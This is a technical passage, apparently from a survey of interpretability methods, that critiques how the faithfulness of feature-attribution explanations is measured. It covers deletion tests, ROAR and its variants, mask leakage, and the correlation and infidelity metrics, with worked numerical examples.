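Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, try to explain what is wrong with this deletion test. The usual complaint, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was unusual. Hase and colleagues think this complaint needs a stronger argument. In their view, replacing the features is clearly what made a given trained model's output fall. Asking what the output would have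 been if such inputs were normal means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues argue that when people hear that a word was important to a prediction, they expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model learns nothing about strange inputs from that data, so its response to them depends heavily on its random starting weights and on technical settings. These weights and settings then influence both the attributions and the faithfulness scores. Hase and colleagues call the results "socially misaligned", a term that Jacovi and Goldberg introduced for explanations that communicate a different kind of information than people expect.

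Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. To remove the word, the software replaces it with a mask symbol, so the altered input is the same for every word. The model's output for this symbol is more or less arbitrary because the symbol never appears in the training data. Suppose the output for "superb" is 0.95. If the output for the mask is 0.90, the word seems to contribute 0.05, but if a different random initialization of the model makes the mask's output 0.20, the word seems to contribute 0.75.

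This argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned. It is less persuasive for an engineer who wants to know how a network would cope with dead pixels in a camera, because the engineer is asking about strange inputs. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that random starting weights affect outputs for ordinary inputs too, so the problem is a matter of degree.

One study tested how much the method of removal matters, using the small language models BERT and RoBERTa with ten random starts each. It removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and used the loss of accuracy as a rough measure of how far the altered text was out-of-distribution. On one dataset, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask symbol. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model often lowered accuracy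 by over 10 points more than the best method did. Some of that loss may not come from the text being out-of-distribution, because a likely word can be evidence for a different answer.

Hase and colleagues then trained new models on ordinary texts together with copies missing most of their words. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of replacement made almost no difference.

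The faithfulness scores changed too. LIME and Anchors are explainers that probe a model with altered versions of the input. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors had a better sufficiency score than LIME with the ordinary models (11.9 versus 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME had the better score with the new ones (27.1 versus 31.0). These are different models, so the explanations themselves may have changed in quality. Scores often got worse overall, which Hase and colleagues attribute to the ordinary models' erratic responses to fragments of text. With those models, it was easier to find a few words that pushed the confidence to 0 or 1.

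### What to put in place of a feature

The baseline value affects the scores even when every input is legitimate. If x₃ has a baseline of 1 in the small model, deleting features 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn takes the output from 4 to 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the AOPC drops from 2.6 to 2.4. Deleting x₄ before x₃ still scores 2.6. Shapley values calculated with the same baseline, (2, 1, 0, 1), rank x₄ above x₃ and so always score 2.6, while A scores 2.6 or 2.4 depending on how the software breaks the tie between x₃ and x₄. An explainer can therefore score lower because the metric uses a different baseline from its own.

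For photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, and acknowledged that both have drawbacks. If the pixels added to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, for instance, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Blurring avoids such sharp edges, but a good classifier can usually identify what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They therefore rejected blurring for deletion, where they wanted the output to fall as quickly as possible. This reason is questionable, because a quick fall is a good sign only if it comes from lost evidence, and a patch of constant colour may also speed up the fall by making the image strange.

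*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a baseline image that may be entirely black. The paper also reports that sharp heat maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion. An explainer's rank can therefore depend on which metric a researcher reports.

Some features have no obvious neutral value. Satellite images, for example, often include infrared and thermal measurements as well as visible colours. Klotz and colleagues point out that a zero in a thermal image has no physical meaning.

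Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found that changing what replaces the deleted features can reverse a ranking. They trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers and explained each with a method suited to its design. The table shows deletion scores for three of the networks; lower is better.

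| Network | Heat map, pixels set to zero | Random pixels set to zero | Heat map, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| ResNet18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny's heat maps scored easily the best of the three when deleted pixels were set to zero, and the worst when they were blurred. Jia and colleagues offer the reasonable explanation that these heat maps pick out small clusters of defects, which may still be recognisable after blurring. They prefer zeros for this task because zero stands for the background in a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero is close to removing that piece of the wafer. But they acknowledge that a wafer with holes in its interior may be out-of-distribution.

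### Random pixels as a control

A deletion score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score from removing pixels in a random order. Lower scores are better, and DenseNet121's heat maps did slightly worse than random order, scoring 0.544 against 0.508. ResNet18's were barely better than random. The heat maps seemed to vary with the type of defect when laid over the wafers, but most of the variation in ResNet18's came from the wafer showing through. Viewed alone, ResNet18's heat maps showed nearly the same blob in the same corner for every wafer.

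Each network needs its own random-order control, because some networks lose confidence faster than others whatever the order of removal. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) already plotted every AOPC curve relative to the curve for a random order. Without this control, a whole set of results may be uninformative. When Cohen and colleagues scored explainers by ordinary pixel deletion, the real heat maps were often hard to distinguish from random ones on all four networks they tried.

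An explainer should at least beat a random deletion order, but even a very good score can mislead. Jia and colleagues tested the RISE explainer on the same wafers and got deletion scores between 0.091 and 0.130, far better than any in the table. RISE makes its heat maps by darkening random parts of an image and recording the output, which is nearly the same operation as the deletion test, so it may have scored well partly because the explainer and the metric share flaws. On photographs of manufactured products, RISE scored between 0.656 and 0.938 and did worse than GradCAM on three of the four networks.

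### Attempts at repair

Some researchers retrain the network after removing the pixels, but the score then describes a different model. Others have tried to make the removal less disruptive.

Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace the highest-ranked patches with realistic content matching the network's second most likely label. If the network's top label for a photograph is "cat" and its second is "dog", they try to paint a dog into those patches. They credit the explanation only if the prediction changes to "dog", and give it more credit if an attribution for "dog" then falls on the repainted patches or on areas that already supported that label.

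This separated real explainers from random heat maps more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.49 for a ResNet, compared with 0.26 for ordinary deletion, and 0.55 for a VGG network, compared with 0.18. On a vision transformer, the distance was about the same as for blurring. SmoothGrad, whose heat maps tend to be scattered over the whole image, came first on the older metrics for several networks, but the new metric ranked GradCAM or FullGrad higher. Cohen and colleagues suspect that scattered damage is especially likely to confuse a network.

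The repair has drawbacks. The generator handles isolated pixels poorly, so the metric uses patches 16 pixels wide. It therefore can't test fine detail, and may be biased towards explainers with coarse heat maps. Painting in a dog adds evidence for "dog" as well as removing evidence for "cat", so the score no longer measures removal alone. The test also works only on images whose second label the generator can draw, which ruled out many classes.

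Cohen and colleagues also showed heat maps to 22 people, who strongly preferred the ones that the new metric ranked first. Their preference is evidence of plausibility but gives little indication of whether the heat maps are faithful.

For large language models, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a fault in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two scores based on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to between 0 and 1, while Soft-NC removes it with that probability. Soft-NS therefore keeps more of the text for explainers that give most words high attributions. On one set of reviews, it kept an average of 80 words for random attributions and about 20 for several established explainers. The random attributions scored 0.132 on Soft-NS, where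 higher is better, while the best established explainer scored 0.089.

Huang and Chan raise all of an explainer's attributions to the same power, chosen so that every explainer keeps the same share of the words on average. They repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve. In the small model, we can write A as (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) and D as (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) without changing the proportions. A then keeps one feature on average and D keeps 3.6, so D looks better, with an expected output of 3.51 against 1.27 for A. If both must keep two features on average, the probabilities become about (0.72, 0.52, 0.38, 0.38) for A and 0.5 throughout for D, and A looks better, with an expected output of 2.11 against 1.75 for D.

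With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models that Huang and Chan tested, but they still beat two or three of the eight explainers on comprehensiveness. Most explainers had an advantage over random attributions only when more than about half of the words were involved. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the explainers put the most important words in the wrong order. The altered text may also still be out-of-distribution, because removed words are replaced with zeros. This was one of the less successful methods in tests by Hase and colleagues, although they used much smaller models.

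A more thorough repair is to make missing words a normal part of training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring hidden words. A mask symbol can hide any share of the words in a training text. A word's importance is how far the score for the predicted output falls when the mask replaces that word. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of such changes within a set tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in this way.

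This answers most of the objection that Hase and colleagues raised, but only for models built like this from the start. Someone who needs to explain an existing model would have to train it further, and would then be explaining a slightly different model. The loss in performance seems moderate, since Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

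Redundancy remains a problem even when every altered input resembles the training data. If a model is good at restoring hidden words, its output may barely change when a word it can infer from the rest of the sentence is masked, even if it relied on that word when it was there. In an extreme case, a model computes max(x₁, x₂) and the two inputs are equal. Masking either one alone doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of zero although together they determine the output entirely.

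## Faithfulness by retraining: the ROAR benchmark

Steerling-8B can handle missing words because it was trained on text with words missing. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", applies a similar idea to the deletion test by training a new network on images with the deleted pixels already removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to get around the out-of-distribution problem, and researchers still use it widely.

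### Remove, retrain, measure

ROAR uses a trained network and an explainer to compute an attribution for every training and test image, then ranks each image's pixels by attribution. It replaces the top 10% of pixels in each image with the dataset's average colour. It then trains a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. It repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the explainer found the pixels that matter, the new networks should do badly, so low accuracy is a good score.

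Hooker and colleagues used an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, to show why they retrain. Their network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

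The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. Each figure for a damaged dataset is an average over five new networks, so running ROAR takes a lot of computation.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet (%) | Birdsnap (%) | Food-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
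| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Three well-known explainers did worse than a random order on all three datasets. They also did worse than an edge detector, which knows nothing about the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't beat random order either. But two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than anything else. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. (The table gives the versions that start from plain gradients.)

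Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. Squaring without the noisy copies made the explainers only slightly better than random. The researchers did notice that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Information in the data and use by the model

ROAR measures accuracy on a retrained network, which differs from the network that was explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if removing some pixels lowers the new network's accuracy, the original network very likely used them. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contain the same information. ROAR can't distinguish these cases until every copy of the information is gone, so they test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. They also exclude models that ignore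 some of their inputs, such as decision stumps. For those models, a random ranking of the inputs can score better than the best possible ranking unless the evaluator recomputes the attributions after each retraining.

Redundant features can make ROAR favour the wrong explanation, even in the small model. Suppose f was trained on data in which x₂ always equals x₁, while x₃ and x₄ vary independently. A rightly ranks x₁ first. But a model retrained without x₁ could learn 3x₂ + x₃x₄, which gives the same output as f on every example, so ROAR would record no loss in performance. Removing x₃ would reduce performance even after retraining, because the other features don't reveal its value. With one feature removed, an explanation that wrongly ranked x₃ first would therefore score better than A.

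ROAR therefore measures which features hold information about the answer that the remaining features lack, not whether a particular model uses that information. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a model with perfect accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the features its designers intended.

An artificial test that Hooker and colleagues ran in support of ROAR illustrates the difference, probably without their intending it. They generated examples with 16 features according to

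x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive, η is noise that all the features share, and ε is a smaller noise. The vector a is zero for 12 of the features, so only four contain any trace of z. Hooker and colleagues then tried the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone, and they count this as a success for ROAR.

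But a least-squares model, the kind they used, benefits from the 12 features. The shared noise is much larger than the signal, and the 12 features help the model estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Haufe and colleagues described the same situation with age and blood pressure. The original model did depend on the "uninformative" features, so the early fall in its accuracy was a largely correct description of that model. The retrained model could manage without them by cancelling the noise among the four informative features. ROAR correctly identified the features that contain the label, but it would have given the wrong answer to a developer who wanted to know what the original model relied on.

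Both kinds of answer are useful. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same choice for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and conclude that the right choice depends on the application. Of the two approaches they tried, one worked better on a credit risk model and the other on a problem in biological discovery.

### Pixels that count against the right answer

Redundancy explains why good explainers get mediocre scores, but it is less clear why they would score worse than chance. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that negative attributions are much of the reason. In one image of a handwritten 7, Integrated Gradients gave negative values to part of the digit that looks like a 1. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels like these stay in the image almost to the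 end, and a retrained network can learn that such a fragment means 7. After Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from images of digits, retrained networks reached 97.0% accuracy when Integrated Gradients set the removal order, compared with 78.6% when the order was random.

When Cai and colleagues instead kept the top 10% of the pixels and removed the rest, so that higher accuracy meant a better score, the ranking looked much better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 83.9% with Integrated Gradients and 63.3% with random order. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, but found that this separated explainers poorly. Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison mixed signed attributions with squared ones, which made ROAR look better at separating explainers than it was.

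They also propose a test that needs less compute and stays closer to the explained network, because it retrains only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients scored 31.6% on this test, compared with 19.1% for random order.

They justify these changes partly on the grounds that Integrated Gradients then scores highest, as its theory predicts. Anyone who accepts that argument can't also use the new scores as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients. But on SwinT, a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients scored almost the same as a random ordering, and Cai and colleagues treat this as a real failure of the explainer.

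### Masks that reveal the class

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it. The new network can then use the position of the painted area to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

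They describe the leak with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what a new network could learn about the class from the altered image, which largely determines the network's accuracy. The first term on the right is what the image adds about the class once the mask is known, which is what ROAR should measure. The second term is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels all have the same fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts towards the left side.

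The leak was large on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, as black-and-white shapes with none of the original pixel values. Networks trained on masks from one version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full photographs.

An explainer can learn to exploit such a leak. The explainer L2X selects a few features and is trained together with a second network that makes predictions from those features alone. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network identified 96% of the digits. One pixel's brightness can't reveal a digit, so the explainer must have recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network retrained for ROAR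 can learn such codes too. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains the evaluating network on images with randomly hidden pixels, so that the pattern of hidden pixels is unrelated to the class during training.

Rong and colleagues instead make the removed pixels hard to detect. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averaging.

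This made the results much more consistent. A ranking of eight explainers should be similar whether the test removes the most important pixels first or the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings were uncorrelated (−0.01). With ROAD's replacement pixels, the correlation was 0.61. The rankings also hardly changed when Rong and colleagues skipped the retraining (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal), so ROAD leaves it out, which cuts the time to score one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

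Skipping the retraining also means that the score once again describes the network that the explainer explained, which may matter more than the time saved. But the two orders of removal could also agree because the same irrelevant property of a heat map improves its score under both.

### Blurring as a way to improve the score

Blurriness seems to be such a property. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that altering an attribution without looking at the model or the data can't add information about the model. They then construct a case in which such an alteration destroys all the attribution's information about the model and still improves its ROAR score.

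In a simple example, the features x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label equals x₁. Depending on the model and the explainer, the attribution is either (2, 1) or (1, 2), with equal probability. ROAR removes the feature with the higher attribution. If the attribution is (2, 1), ROAR removes x₁, and the retrained model can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. If it is (1, 2), x₁ remains and accuracy is 100%. The average accuracy is therefore 75%.

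If we now replace the first number in each attribution with the sum of both, and the second with slightly less than that sum, both attributions become (3, 2.9), so nobody can tell which model or explainer they came from. ROAR then always removes x₁, and accuracy is always 50%. The score improves because the processed attribution, like explanation C, is always the same and happens to suit the data.

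The example is contrived, so Song and colleagues looked for the same effect in real images. They applied two simple alterations to heat maps, a Gaussian blur and max-pooling, which here gives each pixel the highest value in its immediate surroundings. Three datasets, nine kinds of heat map (some of them controls) and three levels of removal gave 81 comparisons for each alteration. The table shows how often the altered maps scored better than the originals.

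| Benchmark | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, and GradCAM's maps, which are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. Even so, the counts are hard to explain by chance, and ROAD's better replacement pixels evidently don't solve the problem. Across the unaltered heat maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

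A reasonable objection to the argument from information is that blurring a noisy heat map may bring it closer to the truth, in which case a better score would be deserved. Similarly, the average of ten noisy measurements contains no more information than the measurements themselves, but it is usually a better estimate than any one of them.

A second experiment is harder to rebut. Without using an explainer, Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area from bird photographs.

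| Share removed | Scattered pixels: accuracy (%) | One rectangle: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, while a large rectangle can hide a whole object. A compact mask therefore has a big advantage even if it is placed at random. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects. It also makes scattered random pixels a poor control for explainers with smooth heat maps. A random block, or a real heat map taken from a different image, would be a fairer comparison.

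### Moving the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to erasing pixels at all. ROAR either keeps a pixel or removes it entirely, so it ignores much of the information in an attribution. Suppose two examples from different classes differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second and not at all in the third, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy then falls only when both of the first two features are removed. The attributions (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) therefore get the same score, although only the first matches the actual difference. The result also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If one of the features pointed along the difference between the classes, removing that feature alone would lower accuracy.

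GOAR moves the image in the direction opposite to the attribution by subtracting a multiple of the attribution from the pixel values. Subtraction can leave a faint pattern that reveals the class, much as a mask does. Park and colleagues therefore add noise to the image and use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make it realistic again. They then retrain a network on the results and, as the multiple increases, count the examples it has misclassified at least once.

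One test with 64 features mixed the correct direction with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD gave every mixture about the same score, while GOAR scored the cleaner ones higher. Another test used tabular datasets from OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes its ground truth from simple models such as logistic regression. On the Adult dataset, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each explainer's top features matched the ground truth. The correlation for ROAR was −0.75, meaning that worse explainers tended to score higher.

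This second test probably makes GOAR look better than it is. In a logistic regression model, the gradient is proportional to the model's weights, so a metric that favours gradients will agree with a ground truth based on those weights. On real datasets, GOAR did rank plain gradients and SmoothGrad highest. Subtracting a gradient from an image makes sense because a gradient is a direction in which the input can move, but it is less clear what subtracting Shapley values, which are shares of the output, from pixel values would mean. GOAR also retrains the network, so, like ROAR, it has trouble showing what the original network used. Park and colleagues accept pixel removal where the aim is only to rank individual pixels.

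### What a ROAR score can support

ROAR is still used. Sarpong and Commey call it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for out-of-distribution inputs. That is a fair response to the main objection to deletion scores, but it doesn't solve the problems of redundancy, leaking masks or the advantage of blurry maps.

In a typical recent case, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an explainer that lowered retrained accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% with half of the pixels removed, further than any other explainer it was compared with. The paper concludes that its explainer is the most accurate at finding features essential to the model's decisions. The result supports a weaker conclusion, that the removed pixels held a lot of information about the class which a new network couldn't recover from the rest. For stronger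 evidence of the paper's conclusion, researchers could blur the other explainers' heat maps to the same smoothness and check whether the new explainer still lowers accuracy the most. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness next to every ROAR score. A test on the original network, such as ROAD, would also help.

A good score is more informative than a bad one, although both describe the explainer as a whole, since each retrained network learns from the entire altered dataset. If accuracy falls much further than it does for random masks of similar shape, the explainer has probably found something important in the data, and a competent model is likely to use at least some of it. If accuracy holds up, the explainer may be poor, but redundancy, negative attributions or a leaking mask could produce the same result. For a biologist who wants to know which measurements contain unique information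 about a disease, ROAR measures nearly the right thing, and it matters little that the retrained model differs from the original.

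## Faithfulness by prediction: correlation and infidelity

ROAR and most deletion scores use an attribution only to rank the features. But someone who reads A will probably conclude from its numbers that x₁ matters four times as much as x₃. Another family of metrics tests these numbers by treating an attribution as a prediction of how far the output will fall when certain features are removed. These metrics also keep the original model, so they avoid the problems of retraining.

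### One feature at a time

The simplest version comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They remove each feature in turn, record how far the probability of the predicted class drops, and correlate the drops with the attributions. They call the drop a "proxy notion of importance". A correlation of 1 means the drops increase linearly with the attributions.

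In the small model, B's numbers equal these drops, so its correlation is 1. A's correlation is 0.943 because A gives x₃ and x₄ less than x₂, although removing any of the three has the same effect.

C also has a correlation of 1, because C is B with 1 subtracted from every number and correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset. The metric therefore ranks C above A, even though C assigns zero to three features that matter. D's correlation is undefined because its numbers are all equal, so calculating it would require dividing by zero.

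Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this metric to compare LIME and SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, with their self-explaining networks. These networks multiply each feature by a coefficient that depends on the input, add up the results, and present the coefficients as the explanation. To remove a feature, they set its coefficient to zero, which avoids feeding the network strange inputs. But the explanation then determines how much the output drops. The small model has this form, with coefficients 2, 1, x₄/2 and x₃/2, which equal A at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Setting the coefficient of x₃ to zero lowers the output by 0.5, as A predicts. Setting x₃ itself to zero lowers it by 1, because the coefficient of x₄ falls too.

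### Several features at a time

Bhatt and colleagues remove subsets of features instead. They fix the size of the subset and calculate

faithfulness correlation = corr ( Σ φᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where the sum runs over the features in the subset S, and the correlation runs over many such subsets. The table shows the calculation for every pair of features in the small model.

| Pair removed | Fall in output | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Sum for D |
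|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁, x₄ | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂, x₄ | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₃, x₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Correlation | | 0.949 | 0.894 | 0.894 | undefined |

B predicts five of the six falls exactly and A only two, yet A now has the higher correlation. B's one mistake is on the last pair, where it counts the product x₃x₄ twice. A's four mistakes are all the same size and in the same direction, so they have little effect on the correlation. C ties with B again.

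Changing the number of features removed at a time reversed the ranking of A and B. That number also determines which explanation scores best.

| Features removed at a time | A | B and C | Explanation with the highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.943 | 1 | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.894 | (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.870 | (2, 1, 0, 0) |

(Adding a constant to every number in the last column, or multiplying them all by a positive number, gives the same correlation.)

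The difference comes from the product. Removing only x₃ makes the whole product vanish, so x₃ appears responsible for all of it. Any three features include at least one of x₃ and x₄, so removing three always makes the product vanish. This adds the same amount to every drop in the output and so has no effect on the correlation.

Researchers have to pick a subset size and rarely test every subset of that size. For example, *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes an explainer based on variance, used 100 runs with subsets of six features. A dataset with 20 features has 38,760 such subsets. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

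How much of the input is perturbed may matter less on real data than in the small model. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explainers for models that process documents, found that faithfulness correlation ranked the explainers similarly whether it perturbed 20%, 40% or 60% of the input. That range doesn't include removing one feature at a time, the case where B beats A.

### Penalising the error itself

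Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with the average squared error of the prediction:

infidelity = E [ ( I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a perturbation, which lists how much to subtract from each feature, and E is the average over the perturbations considered. I·φ multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. When every feature has the value 1 and a baseline value of 0, I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity scores are better.

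Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for the change. They wanted to allow perturbations other than setting features to a fixed baseline, such as adding random noise, and they found correlation harder to optimise. In the small model, the change has another benefit:

| Features removed at a time | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
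| 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

C is now last in every row because it predicts far too small a fall. On pairs, A's four errors of 0.5 add as much to the score as B's single error of 1. D gets a perfect score in the last row because removing everything at once tests only whether the attributions add up to the output.

Infidelity has the opposite weakness to correlation, because it penalizes differences of scale that may not matter. Suppose a program rescales A so that its largest number is 1, a common step before drawing a heat map. A becomes (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and its infidelity on pairs rises from 0.167 to 1.96, which is worse than D's. One remedy would be to multiply each explanation by the single number that minimizes its infidelity before scoring. On pairs, the scores would then be 0.07 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.56 for D and 1.5 for C.

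Infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its input, so the attribution should be an effect per unit of input. If x₁ were 3, its Shapley value would be 6, and multiplying that by a change of 3 would predict a fall of 18 instead of 6. Yeh and colleagues adjust the formula for explanations that, like Shapley values, already include the input, and recommend comparing these separately from per-unit explanations.

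Infidelity often disagrees with other metrics. *DocXEval*, for example, found no correlation between infidelity and the other faithfulness metrics it used. Scale may partly explain such disagreement, because infidelity is in squared units of output, which makes its scores hard to compare across models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new examples. Across all datasets and models, this metric had a correlation of 0.63 with faithfulness correlation but only 0.12 with infidelity. Within a single dataset, model and data split, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.43.

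### Deriving the best explanation

Because infidelity is an average squared error, basic calculus gives the explanation that minimises it. Write Δ for the fall in output, f(x) − f(x − I). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to φ is zero:

2 E [ I ( I·φ − Δ ) ] = 0

Rearranging gives

φ* = ( E [ I Iᵀ ] )⁻¹ E [ I Δ ]

where I Iᵀ is the table of products between every two entries of I. This is ordinary least-squares regression, in which the perturbations are the data and the attributions are the coefficients. The inverse exists only if the perturbations are varied enough. With a single perturbation, such as removing everything, many explanations tie for first place, as A and D did.

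For pairs in the small model, each feature belongs to three pairs and shares one pair with each other feature. If T is the sum of the attributions, the equation for each feature becomes 2φᵢ + T = the total fall over its three pairs, which is 9, 7, 6 and 6 for the four features. Adding the four equations gives 6T = 28, so T is about 4.67 and the best explanation is about (2.17, 1.17, 0.67, 0.67). This is A with one sixth added to each attribution, and its infidelity is 0.056.

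Even the best explanation doesn't reach zero, because no list of four numbers can fully describe a product. A mediocre score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that the model isn't additive. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports a measure of the model's additivity next to each score so that readers can tell the two cases apart.

The formula also shows that the choice of perturbations decides which explainer wins. Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explainers are optimal for particular perturbations:

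| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity | In the small model |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| Removing one feature | The fall caused by removing that feature | B |
| Removing all features together | Any explanation that adds up to the whole fall | A, D and many others |
| Removing subsets, weighted as for Shapley values | Shapley values | A |

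(In the last row, the weight of the full set is infinite, which forces the attributions to add up to the output.)

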